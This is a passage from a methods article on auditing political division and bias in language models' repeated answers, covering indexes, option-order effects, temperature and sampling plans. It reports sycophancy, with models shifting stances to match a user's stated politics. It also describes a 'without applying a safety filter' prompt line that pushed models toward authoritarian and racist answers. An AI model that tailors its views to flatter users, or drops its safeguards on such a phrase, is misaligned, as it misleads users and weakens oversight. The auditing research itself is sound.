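| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Following the wording | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Leaning with the wording | 23% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.29 |

All three have a mean of 0.5 and a pooled p=1 index of 1, so only the split distinguishes them.

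An auditor who samples answers has to correct the second part for chance, because even a coin-tosser's average will differ a little between wordings. With *n* draws per wording, the correction is

$$\text{between}=\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}_w)-\frac{\overline{s_w^2}}{n}$$

where $\bar{x}_w$ is the average stance score for wording *w* and $s_w^2$ is the corrected variance of its draws. Without it, a coin-tosser with five draws per wording would appear to have a variance of 0.20 between wordings.

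Language was one of the largest factors in the experiment, often shifting a model's coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. That is small on a 20-point scale, and much smaller than the effect of assigning a role. Gemma 3 12B scored −7.42 on economics as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. The wording of the instruction and the format of the answer labels also had clear effects, while numerical precision mattered least for the larger models. But small shifts in a coordinate don't rule out larger changes in individual answers, because those changes can cancel out.

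One introductory text, which told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much larger effect. In a follow-up experiment in English, where models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this text moved the social coordinate 0.59 to 3.12 points toward the authoritarian end. It also raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on the four-option scale. An auditor who added such a line to reduce refusals would also change the answers.

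### How option order can fake division

Suppose an auditor asks a model the same question 100 times, with "support" first in half of the prompts and "oppose" first in the other half. A model that always picks the first option will give 50 answers at each pole, for a mean of 0.5 and an index of 1, the same scores as a model that is truly split. The base version of Mistral Nemo, which Aldahoul and colleagues dropped from their comparison, answered "Support" to every survey question when that option came first and "Oppose" to every question when "Oppose" came first.

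Alternating the option order is standard advice because it removes position bias from the mean, but it turns that bias into apparent division in the index. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that flipping the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then used each order for half of its samples. That is sensible for an average, but if a model always answers 0.6 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the combined samples have an index of 0.2 even though the model never varies within either order.

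An auditor can detect the problem by computing the index within each option order before pooling the answers. For the model that always picks the first option, the index is 0 in each order and 1 in the pooled answers. For a model that picks at random with equal odds, the index is close to 1 in each order and when pooled. The pooled p=1 index can't be lower than the average of the two separate ones, and a large gap means the order is producing the division. A small gap may come from sample size alone. With 50 draws in each order, the index for the random picker averages 0.89 within each order and 0.92 when pooled.

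The index can also fail to show a mild position bias. If a model gives the left-wing answer every time when it comes first and 80% of the time when it comes second, the indexes for the two orders are 0 and 0.4, and their average, 0.2, equals the pooled index. The rescaled variance averages 0.32 within orders but is 0.36 when pooled, so it is worth computing both ways too.

Models can also favour an option's letter rather than its position in the list. Research reviewed in *GYROval* suggests that the letter often has the stronger effect. Debevc and colleagues therefore used four presentations, reversing the options, the letters, both or neither. The table shows how two models that ignore the options' content would answer.

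| Presentation | Always picks the first option | Always picks the letter A |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement first, letters A to D | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Agreement first, letters A to D | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Disagreement first, letters D to A | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Agreement first, letters D to A | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

If the auditor groups these answers only by which option came first, the model that always picks A still looks evenly split within each group. Computing the index separately for each of the four presentations gives 0 for both models. According to *GYROval*, telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason first. When an auditor can reach a model only through a provider's interface and gets back only text, reordering the options is the only workable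 remedy.

Complete position bias is rare, but milder forms are common. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of replications of political science studies, had a model choose between paired items, showing each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed 8.8% of choices in one study and 8.5% in another, while repeating 493 identical requests changed only 1.4%. In the second study, the average position bias was almost zero because the choices changed in both directions. Similarly, *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that using one fixed order would have misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, even though the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions when the option order changed.

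### Models that ignore the question

Averaging the four presentations is good experimental design, but it can make a model that ignores the question look centrist. After averaging, a model that always picks the first option, always picks the same letter or guesses at random lands at the exact centre of the Political Compass. With only the original order, always picking the first option would give 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social axis, a substantial authoritarian lean.

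If the index is pooled across presentations, a model that follows option position or guesses at random would look like a divided centrist. The position follower scores 1, and the random guesser scores 0.67 on a four-point scale. Computing the index within each presentation identifies the position follower, but the guesser still scores 0.67.

Debevc and colleagues added a check that looks at individual statements. They took the option that each model considered likeliest and calculated two shares. One was the share of answers at either end of the scale ("strongly disagree" or "strongly agree"). The other was the share pointing in an expected direction, which was the assigned role's politics or, for models with no role or a centrist one, the libertarian left. Random guessing gives 50% on both measures. These are some of the results for the economic statements:

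| Model and role | Extreme answers | Answers in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no role | 79% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B, no role | 61% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B, centrist | 21% | 64% |

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, landed near the centre even though nearly four-fifths of its most likely answers were extreme. If those answers were split symmetrically between the two sides, the p=1 index would be 0.86. But the model's answers pointed in the expected direction only half the time in every role, including the four with clear left-right and libertarian-authoritarian positions. A model with real but mixed opinions should have moved toward those positions, as the larger models mostly did. The researchers reasonably conclude that Gemma 3 1B was not responding to the content of the statements.

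When told to be a centrist, the 27B model reached the centre differently, mostly by replacing strong answers with mild ones. Nearly as many of its answers leaned left as before.

### Agreeing with everything

Survey designers often word some statements to favor the left and others to favor the right, because people tend to agree with whatever they read. A model that agrees with both "taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall" gives one answer at each political pole. If it always agrees with both, its pooled index is 1, but its index for each statement is 0.

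On the Political Compass, agreeing is left-wing for nine economic statements and right-wing for nine. Among the social statements that count toward the score, agreeing points in one direction for 12 and in the other for 31. If each statement counted equally, a model that strongly agreed with everything would have an index of 1 on economics and 0.56 on social issues. It would seem to have deeply mixed economic views and a clear social lean only because it agreed with every statement.

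Language models may not have the human tendency to agree. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models two-option questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. He then rephrased them as yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" He concluded that in English the models favoured "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

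The first rephrasing supports this. Gemma 2 27B chose the second option, such as "void", 409 times out of 3,394 in the original version and answered "no" 996 times in the yes-or-no version. The second rephrasing doesn't support it, because "no" there corresponds to the first option, which Gemma had originally chosen 2,985 times. A consistent model would have said "no" equally often, but Gemma did so only 1,605 times. Braun reports an increase because he compares 1,605 with the original 409.

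In his data, however, all five models moved toward the second option in both rephrasings. They may have tended to reject the claim in the question, or they may have favored the first option in the original version because it always came first. Either way, an auditor can't assume that models share the human bias. It is safer to word each statement in both directions and compute the index separately for each.

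### Which wordings count as the same question

Paraphrases of a question should differ by more than a comma, or they will hide the effect of wording, but they must still ask the same thing. "Should the government raise taxes on high earners?" and "Should the rich finally pay their fair share?" are different questions, because the second suggests an answer. Treating them as interchangeable would exaggerate the effect of wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. The tutorial is about prompts for models that rate texts, but its advice works equally well for political questions. An auditor who includes slanted questions should analyse them separately, as a test of how the model treats different users.

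The effect of wording varies a good deal between studies. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how far they would support online content, then repeated the question with new wording and a reversed five-point scale. The answers differed by an average of 1.05 points for tweets and 0.81 for news, or 0.26 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the wording and the scale changed together, their separate effects are unknown. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), smaller models sometimes switched their votes on a motion when the prompt changed, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were highly stable. The overall political patterns persisted in both groups.

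Wording can also matter less than other choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined a test in which judge models decided whether answers were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find out which factors matter before spending the main budget.

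Tests should also vary whether the model reasons before it answers. When the Qwen models in Debevc's follow-up experiment reasoned first, the spread of their social scores across prompts typically fell by 44%, and their economic scores moved 0.33 points to the left on average. The runs with and without reasoning used different temperatures, which may explain part of the difference.

### Keeping languages apart

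The auditor should report separate figures for each language and use the Wasserstein distance to compare them. If a model always sides with the left in English and with the right in French, pooling the languages gives an index of 1, even though someone who uses only one of them sees the model take the same side every time.

*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, found that the prompt's language affected political neutrality more than the choice of model did, but all the systematic factors together accounted for only 12% of the variance between passages. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language shifted the models' positions but usually did not change how the assigned roles compared with one another. The shifts were about as large in Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian as in French and German. The researchers suspect that the shifts come from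 translation and from differences in how models process each language, and do not take them as evidence of separate political views.

Language may matter more on international disputes. Alali and colleagues asked models about seven issues involving countries with different languages, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and the models reversed their stance between languages in 36.7% of cases. Chance may explain some of these reversals, as it may some of their other results, but Barmettler's results on Swiss referendums are firmer evidence that at least some models change sides between languages.

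The gap between a model's answers in two languages can change with the prompt, so an auditor can't measure it once and subtract it from later results. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers in English, Spanish and French, first with neutral prompts and then with five political identities from Argentina. Qwen-2.5 showed no clear language shift under neutral prompts but did under four of the five identities. Mistral Large showed clear shifts under neutral prompts that did not reappear when it was assigned an identity.

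### What temperature does to the index

If the answer is a single token, changing the temperature from 1 to *T* changes the probability of option *i* from $p_i$ to

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives the left-wing answer a probability of 0.45, the neutral answer 0.15 and the right-wing answer 0.40. At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared and divided by the sum of the squares, 0.385.

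| Temperature | Left | Neutral | Right | Mean | Index, p=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Lowering the temperature at first makes this model look more divided, because its neutral answers disappear before its right-wing ones. At temperature 0, it gives only left-wing answers, even though it was nearly evenly split before.

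Temperature 0 also exaggerates the effect of wording, because it can turn a small difference in probabilities into complete division between prompts. Suppose a second wording swaps the two larger probabilities, so that the left-wing answer has 0.40 and the right-wing answer 0.45. At temperature 1, the rescaled variance is about 0.85 within wordings and 0.0025 between them. At temperature 0, every answer to the first wording is left-wing and every answer to the second is right-wing, so the variance is 0 within wordings and 1 between them.

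Debevc and colleagues saw this pattern in their four largest models when they varied the temperature from 0 to 2. The total amount of variation stayed roughly constant, but at low temperatures more of it came from differences between prompts. The effect was strong in the Qwen models, while the Gemma models' results changed little with temperature. The researchers recommend temperature 1, partly because, they say, it maximises the differences between political roles. But in their own curves, those differences shrink steadily as the temperature rises. The better reason to use temperature 1 is that it doesn't inflate sensitivity to the prompt.

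With longer answers, the formula does not give the probabilities of the final positions. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) explains that temperature affects every token, and the early tokens influence the position the model eventually takes. Settings other than 1 can therefore bias the average answer as well as its spread. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also found that temperature changed the average survey answer, and that answers at lower temperatures matched human surveys less closely. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about COVID-19 treatments from supplied articles. The models echoed the articles' ideology most closely at moderate temperatures and less at low ones.

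In other studies, temperature made little difference. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) raised it from 0 to 0.7, and the models' average agreement with matched people changed only from 0.542 to 0.540. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) tried settings from 0.2 to 2.0 and found that they affected the format and length of answers more than the scores. A model that gives one option a probability of 0.99 will behave much the same at any of the usual settings. Temperature matters more the closer a model is to an even split, so results from undivided models are weak evidence about divided ones.

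The right temperature depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Question | Temperature |
|---|---|
| What do users of this product get? | The product's own setting, or the provider's default |
| How divided are the model's own probabilities? | 1 |
| What is the single likeliest answer, and does it change with the wording? | 0 |

Auditors can't always choose the temperature. *Expressing Social Emotions*, for example, includes a reasoning model that accepts only its default. Where the provider allows it, auditors can repeat part of the audit at a second temperature to see whether the ranking of models depends on the setting.

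### When 1,000 draws are worth 64

An auditor who wants to describe a model's answers to a question in general, and not just to one wording of it, needs a sample of wordings. Draws from the same wording tend to resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information than a draw from a new wording. The usual measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between wordings:

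$$\rho=\frac{\text{variance between wordings}}{\text{variance between wordings}+\text{variance within wordings}}$$

The constructed model that answered at pole 1 in 23% of draws with one wording and 77% with the other has a ρ of about 0.3.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard correction from survey research to prompts built from shared templates. If *N* draws come in groups of *m* per wording, they are worth roughly

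$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent draws. With a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 draws from 20 wordings are worth 1,000/15.7, or about 64. If the auditor takes the same number of draws from 200 wordings, they are worth 1,000/2.2, or about 455.

| 1,000 draws | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wordings, 50 draws each | 169 | 64 | 33 |
| 50 wordings, 20 draws each | 345 | 149 | 81 |
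| 200 wordings, 5 draws each | 714 | 455 | 294 |

More draws from the same 20 wordings would hardly help. No number of them can provide more information than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent draws. Messing similarly points out that when confidence intervals ignore the variance between prompts, collecting more data makes them narrower but not more accurate.

Correlations measured on other tasks are often higher than 0.3. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same items ten times on one benchmark and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave about as much information as one or two independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 in tests of computer code. Those figures reflect differences between items, some much harder than others. Paraphrases of one political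 question should differ less, so an auditor should estimate the correlation from a pilot instead of using a value from another task.

These calculations apply to an average over wordings, such as the mean bias score. If the auditor wants to know how divided the model is on one exact prompt, 50 draws in separate conversations are still 50 independent observations. General advice on evaluating models can therefore mislead an auditor who is measuring division. In Kishore's simulated example, repeating one setup five times raised the reliability of the scores only from 0.74 to 0.78, while using four prompt wordings once each raised it to 0.84. Kishore concludes that repetition is the least efficient use of resources. That holds for average scores, but an auditor can't measure division between draws without repetition.

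Publishing the raw counts for each prompt lets readers answer both kinds of question. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a safety test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. The published result was only that four prompts had produced a problem, so readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, which is the figure that matters to users.

### A sampling plan

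For the mean bias score alone, the best number of draws per wording depends on the cost of writing and checking a new wording, $c_w$, and the cost of a draw, $c_d$:

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_w}{c_d}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If adding a new wording takes as much effort as 50 draws, and the correlation between draws from the same wording is 0.3, the best number is about 11 draws per wording. That is too few for the p=1 index, which averages only about 0.75 with ten draws from an evenly split model. One set of draws can't serve both purposes efficiently, so it is better to collect two sets.

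| Set | Prompts | Draws per prompt | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 200 | 5 | Mean bias score, and corrected variance within and between prompts |
| Deep | 8 | 125 | Median-centred and midpoint-centred indexes for each prompt |

This plan requires 2,000 usable answers per question. With a correlation of 0.3, the broad set estimates the mean as precisely as about 455 independent draws would. Using all 2,000 answers on 20 prompts with 100 draws each would give the precision of only 65. In the deep set, a model that splits evenly between the poles would have an average p=1 index of 0.93, close to its true value of 1.

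The auditor can get 200 prompts for a multiple-choice question by combining ten checked paraphrases with five neutral instructions and the four presentations of options and letters. Prompts that share a paraphrase may get similar answers, so the auditor should compare the average answers across the ten paraphrases. If these averages differ widely, the sample is closer to ten independent wordings than to 200, and adding paraphrases will help more than adding instructions.

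The auditor should choose the eight prompts in the deep set at random, two from each presentation, rather than pick the ones that looked most divided in the broad set. The auditor computes the index for each of the eight before pooling, so a model that always picks the first option scores 0, not 1. The average variance in the deep set should be close to the variance within prompts in the broad set. If it isn't, the eight prompts are probably unusual, and the auditor should add more.

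Each combination of language, kind of user and temperature needs its own set of draws, so the total rises quickly. A smaller version uses 900 draws per set, with five from each of 100 prompts and 100 from each of four prompts, one per presentation. If draws from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 500 draws from the 100 prompts are still worth about 227 independent ones.

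## Testing the index on models whose behaviour is known

If an unfamiliar model gets an index of 0.4, the cause may be the model, the prompts, the judge or the software. Auditors can find out by first running the whole procedure on answers whose pattern they already know. Answers generated by a few lines of code test the design and the arithmetic. Answers from a real model instructed which side to take also test the prompts and the scoring.

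### Seven constructed models

Suppose an audit has 20 questions, each with five options scored from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right). It asks each question with four distinct prompts, one for each combination of option order (left-wing or right-wing options first) and user (sounding left-wing or right-wing).

The table gives the readings for seven constructed models with unlimited draws. The guesser picks each of the five options equally often, and the one-sided extremist always answers 0. The last two columns give the average Wasserstein distance (p=1) across questions, first between the answers in the two option orders and then between the answers to the two users.

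| Model | Mean | Pooled index | Median-centred, per question | Midpoint-centred, per question | Order gap | User gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper between the poles | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed opposite extremes by question | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform guesser | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| First-option picker | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
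| One-sided extremist | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower of the user's views | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

The pooled index is 1 for four of the seven models, including the first-option picker, which has no political views. It is 0 for both the model that is always neutral and the one that is always far left.

The other five readings together distinguish all seven models. Among the four with a pooled index of 1, the median-centred index identifies the model with fixed extremes, the order gap identifies the first-option picker, and the user gap identifies the follower, which leaves the coin-flipper. Among the other three, the midpoint-centred index separates the neutral model from the two that always take an extreme position, and the mean distinguishes those two. If the auditor leaves out any one of the five readings, at least two models look the same.

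In a real audit with 20 draws per prompt, or 80 per question, the coin-flipper's median-centred index averages 0.91 instead of 1, and its two gaps average 0.09 instead of 0.

Some models outside the table would have the same readings as one inside it. A model that is neutral in 40% of its draws and at each pole in 30% has the same readings as the guesser, and they can be distinguished only by the percentages at each point. A model that agrees with every statement can have the same readings as the one with fixed extremes, and such models exist. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) tested 56 models on a personality questionnaire and found five that gave the same number for every item, whichever way the item was worded. Most were small, but one was the larger TildeOpen-30b.

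### The closest published measurement

No study seems to have applied any other polarization or bimodality index to a model's repeated political answers either. *BIPOLAR* (Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík, 2025) compares the sentiment scores that five models gave to statements about Russia with those they gave to statements about Ukraine. Despite its name, it does not apply such an index to repeated answers.

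The closest calculation is in a study of stereotypes. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, took 12,000 Reddit posts in four languages and had six older models choose between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical version of each, ten times per post. If *X* of the ten choices are stereotypical, the post's score is

$$B=\frac{2|X-5|}{10}$$

With two options, this score equals 1 minus the p=1 index. For each combination of model, language and type of stereotype, the average score was between 0.17 and 0.46, so the average index was between 0.54 and 0.83.

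Sun calculates that a coin-flipper would average 0.246 over ten draws, an index of 0.754. For the three commercial models, 11 of the 12 language averages were below 0.246, so their choices were more evenly split than coin tosses. Independent draws with fixed probabilities can't be more evenly split than that on average, whatever the model's opinions. Each detailed score is based on 1,000 posts, so chance can't explain values as low as 0.17 either.

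Position bias is a likely cause. Sun balanced the order of the two options, so a model that always picked the first one would split its answers exactly five to five. Sun recommends checking whether the repetitions were independent, and scoring each option order separately would be one way to check.

### Building the same cases from a real model

An auditor can make a real model imitate each of the seven patterns by giving it a persona, a role described in the system prompt. The simplest set has one far-left and one far-right persona.

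| Pattern | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Always neutral | A persona told to give both sides equal weight |
| Coin-flipper | Left or right persona, chosen at random for every draw |
| Fixed opposite extremes | Left persona on ten questions, right persona on the other ten |
| Uniform guesser | One of five personas from far left to far right, chosen at random for every draw |
| First-option picker | The persona whose side comes first in the list |
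| One-sided extremist | Left persona every time |
| Follower | The persona that matches the user |

Personas are a better way to vary a model's answers than a higher temperature. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 open-ended questions and measured how widely the opinions in their answers spread. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made almost no difference. Giving the model a one-sentence occupation, such as elementary school teacher, increased the spread 2.5 times as much as the best of the alternatives that need little compute, which included the higher temperature.

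The auditor can also mix the personas unequally. If both always answer at their own pole, a 70 to 30 mixture should have a p=1 index of 0.6. Real personas are less obedient, so the auditor needs to know what each one actually answers. If the right persona gives a share *s* of the answers, and $L_k$ and $R_k$ are the shares of the left and right personas' answers at or below point *k*, the mixture has

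$$F_k=(1-s)L_k+sR_k$$

and Leik's formula turns these shares into an expected index. Suppose the left persona answers 0 in 80% of draws and 0.25 in the rest, while the right persona answers 1 in 30%, 0.75 in 50% and 0.5 in 20%. An even mixture has a mean of 0.41 and an index of 0.73. To get a neutral mean, the auditor would have to use the right persona in 62% of draws, and the index would then be 0.68.

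The expected index should come from answers scored by hand. If the judge model scores both the separate personas and the mixture, its mistakes will affect both in the same way, and the expected and measured indexes will match even if the scores are wrong. The judge's input should include the answer but not the persona's description.

The persona has to be chosen at random for every draw. If an auditor takes exactly five answers from each persona, a perfectly obedient model will always score 1. A model that answers by coin flip reaches 0.6 in only 89% of ten-draw samples, so fixing the split at five each would make the audit look better at detecting division than it is.

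A persona's label is also a poor guide to its answers. Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had four small models answer the Political Compass as 200,000 synthetic characters, then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each description. These are the average changes on the economic axis, where negative numbers are moves to the left:

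| Model | "Right-authoritarian" | "Left-libertarian" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.18 | −2.18 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.60 | −1.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.29 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.19 | +0.16 |

Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that the models resist moving further left, but on this axis that is true only of Qwen and Llama. Llama even moved slightly to the right when told to be left-libertarian. The other two models moved further left than right.

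A persona that combines an economic and a social label can work on one subject and fail on the other. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the seven models with more than one billion parameters played an authoritarian left-winger. On average, 74% of their most likely answers to economic statements were left-wing, but only 48% of their most likely answers to social statements were authoritarian, about what guessing would give. It is safer to use purely economic personas on economic questions and to keep only the questions on which the two personas reliably take opposite sides.

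Equal numbers of requests will also fail to produce an even mixture if the model refuses one persona more often than the other. *Framing the Narrative* reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of prompts that described the user, and failed to do so more often when the user was conservative. The auditor should replace each refusal with another draw from the same persona, and report the refusals.

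### Published answers to practise on

Auditors can build many of these mixtures from existing responses, without querying a model. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4.3, 70 political questions with five answer labels. Each model answered every question ten times without a persona and ten times as each of 12 personas, for a total of 63,700 responses at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts, data and code are public.

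The personas come in three strengths, so auditors can construct mild splits as well as extreme ones. The assigned persona explained 88% of the variance in economic positions, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. But ten answers per persona are too few for a precise index on one question, and the data can't test a judge because the models had to reply with a single label.

Other collections are less suitable. *Political Plasticity* (2026) uses twenty yes-or-no questions in which "yes" always counts as support for freedom, so a model that says yes to everything would be indistinguishable from a committed libertarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) provides cleaned descriptions of the synthetic characters, which an auditor can use to generate new answers. The auditor can choose clearly opposed characters from this large set using the method of *Ideology-Based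 LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), which favours those far from the centre of the Political Compass and well inside one quadrant.

Some existing models already follow the user's views, so auditors can test for that pattern without personas. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the user identified as a progressive Democrat, it was 85% to 93%.

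The move to the right was about eight times as large as the move to the left, measured by Wasserstein distance. An auditor who compared only the answers given to left-wing and unidentified users would therefore have missed most of the sycophancy. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models what an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, so a prompt that doesn't identify the user is not a neutral midpoint between left-wing and right-wing users.

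Real followers also shift their answers between users much less than the constructed one does. On a stance scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average on the Political Compass moved from 0.23 to 0.62 for the conservative user. *Framing the Narrative* found smaller differences between liberal and conservative users in newer models, equivalent to 0.15 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.37 for Qwen 3.6 27B. A test that detects only user gaps near 1 would miss all four models.

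Real models that choose their answers at random seem to be rarer, at least in multiple choice. *Framing the Narrative* repeated its prompts five times, and nine of its ten models contradicted themselves in no more than 8.7% of multiple-choice cases, so auditors will usually have to use personas to produce this pattern.

### Detection and false alarms

An auditor needs a threshold on the index to decide whether a model's answers are divided. The detection rate is the share of truly divided cases that reach the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other cases that reach it. For a model that gives only the two most extreme answers, both rates can be calculated from the binomial distribution. The table shows the chance that the index, computed from 20 sampled answers to one prompt, reaches each of three thresholds.

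| True split | True index | 0.4 or more | 0.6 or more | 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1.0 | 99.7% | 96% | 74% |
| 70 to 30 | 0.6 | 89% | 58% | 23% |
| 80 to 20 | 0.4 | 59% | 20% | 3% |
| 90 to 10 | 0.2 | 13% | 1% | under 0.1% |

A threshold of 0.6 detects 96% of nearly even splits and wrongly flags 1% of 90 to 10 splits. It also flags a fifth of 80 to 20 splits and misses over two-fifths of 70 to 30 splits. Whether those count as errors depends on how uneven a split can be and still count as divided, which the auditor has to decide before the audit.

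The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of questions. If a model splits 90 to 10 on all 20 questions, the chance of flagging at least one is 20% with a threshold of 0.6 and 94% with a threshold of 0.4.

These calculations assume that every answer is scored correctly, but tests on persona mixtures give rates that include the effect of the judge's mistakes. The auditor runs, say, 100 evenly mixed cases and 100 cases mixed 90 to 10 through the full procedure, and counts how many of each reach the threshold. These cases should be different from the ones used to choose the threshold, because a threshold tends to look better on the cases it was fitted to. Even if none of 100 undivided cases reaches the threshold, the 95% Wilson interval includes false-alarm rates of up to almost 4%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 380 undivided cases without a false alarm.

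No threshold on the index can deal with the uniform guesser, whose true index is exactly 0.6. The auditor can look at the percentages and also check whether assigning the model opposite political roles changes its answers.

The gaps between users and between option orders need their own thresholds, because two sets of answers always differ a little. Yao measured this by randomly splitting answers collected under identical conditions into halves. About 30% of the groups of similar opinions in one half had no close match in the other. Abboud and colleagues ran a similar check on their Political Bias Index by comparing answers without swapping the countries. Most of the index reflected ordinary differences between any two answers. Swapping the countries added only 1.24 points for countries in conflict and 0.57 for the controls.

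With 80 answers to each kind of user, a coin-flipper shows a user gap above 0.15 about 5% of the time by chance. A gap of 0.15 is as large as the real one for Claude Haiku 5.5, so detecting sycophancy this mild would take several hundred answers to each kind of user when the model's answers also vary between draws.

### A complete audit on invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests a chatbot on 20 political questions in English, at the provider's default temperature of 1. Each question has five options, written out without letter labels and scored from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right). The auditor uses two wordings, two option orders and two kinds of user, left-wing and right-wing, so each question has eight exact prompts.

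The auditor collects 20 usable answers to each prompt, or 3,200 in total. This takes 3,240 requests, because the model refuses 40 times. Abortion prompts account for 31 of these refusals, and the refusal rate on them is 16%.

The auditor sets two rules before starting. A question counts as divided between draws if the p=1 index, computed for each exact prompt and then averaged over the eight prompts, is at least 0.6. A difference between users or option orders counts if it is above 0.2. In a trial on persona mixtures, the first rule flags all 100 evenly mixed cases and none of the 100 mixed 90 to 10.

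The chatbot's mean bias score is 0.50. The table shows what lies behind it.

| Questions | Mean | Median-centred, per question | Midpoint-centred, per question | Median-centred, per prompt | User gap | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten questions, including pensions and trade | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Carbon tax, abortion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
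| Policing, defence spending | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, unions, school choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Rent control | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear power | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Voting age | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The index for all 3,200 answers pooled is 0.43, which looks like moderate division but doesn't show where the division comes from. More than half of the extreme answers (640 of 1,120) are on the four questions where the model never changes its answer.

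Only rent control and nuclear power meet the rule for division between draws. Their indexes per prompt, 0.80 and 0.85, are close to the 0.82 that a model answering by fair coin flip would average with 20 draws. Their corrected variances within prompts, rescaled so that an even split between the poles averages 1, are 1.00 and 1.02. The gaps between users and orders are well within the range expected by chance, and the two wordings never differ by more than 0.03.

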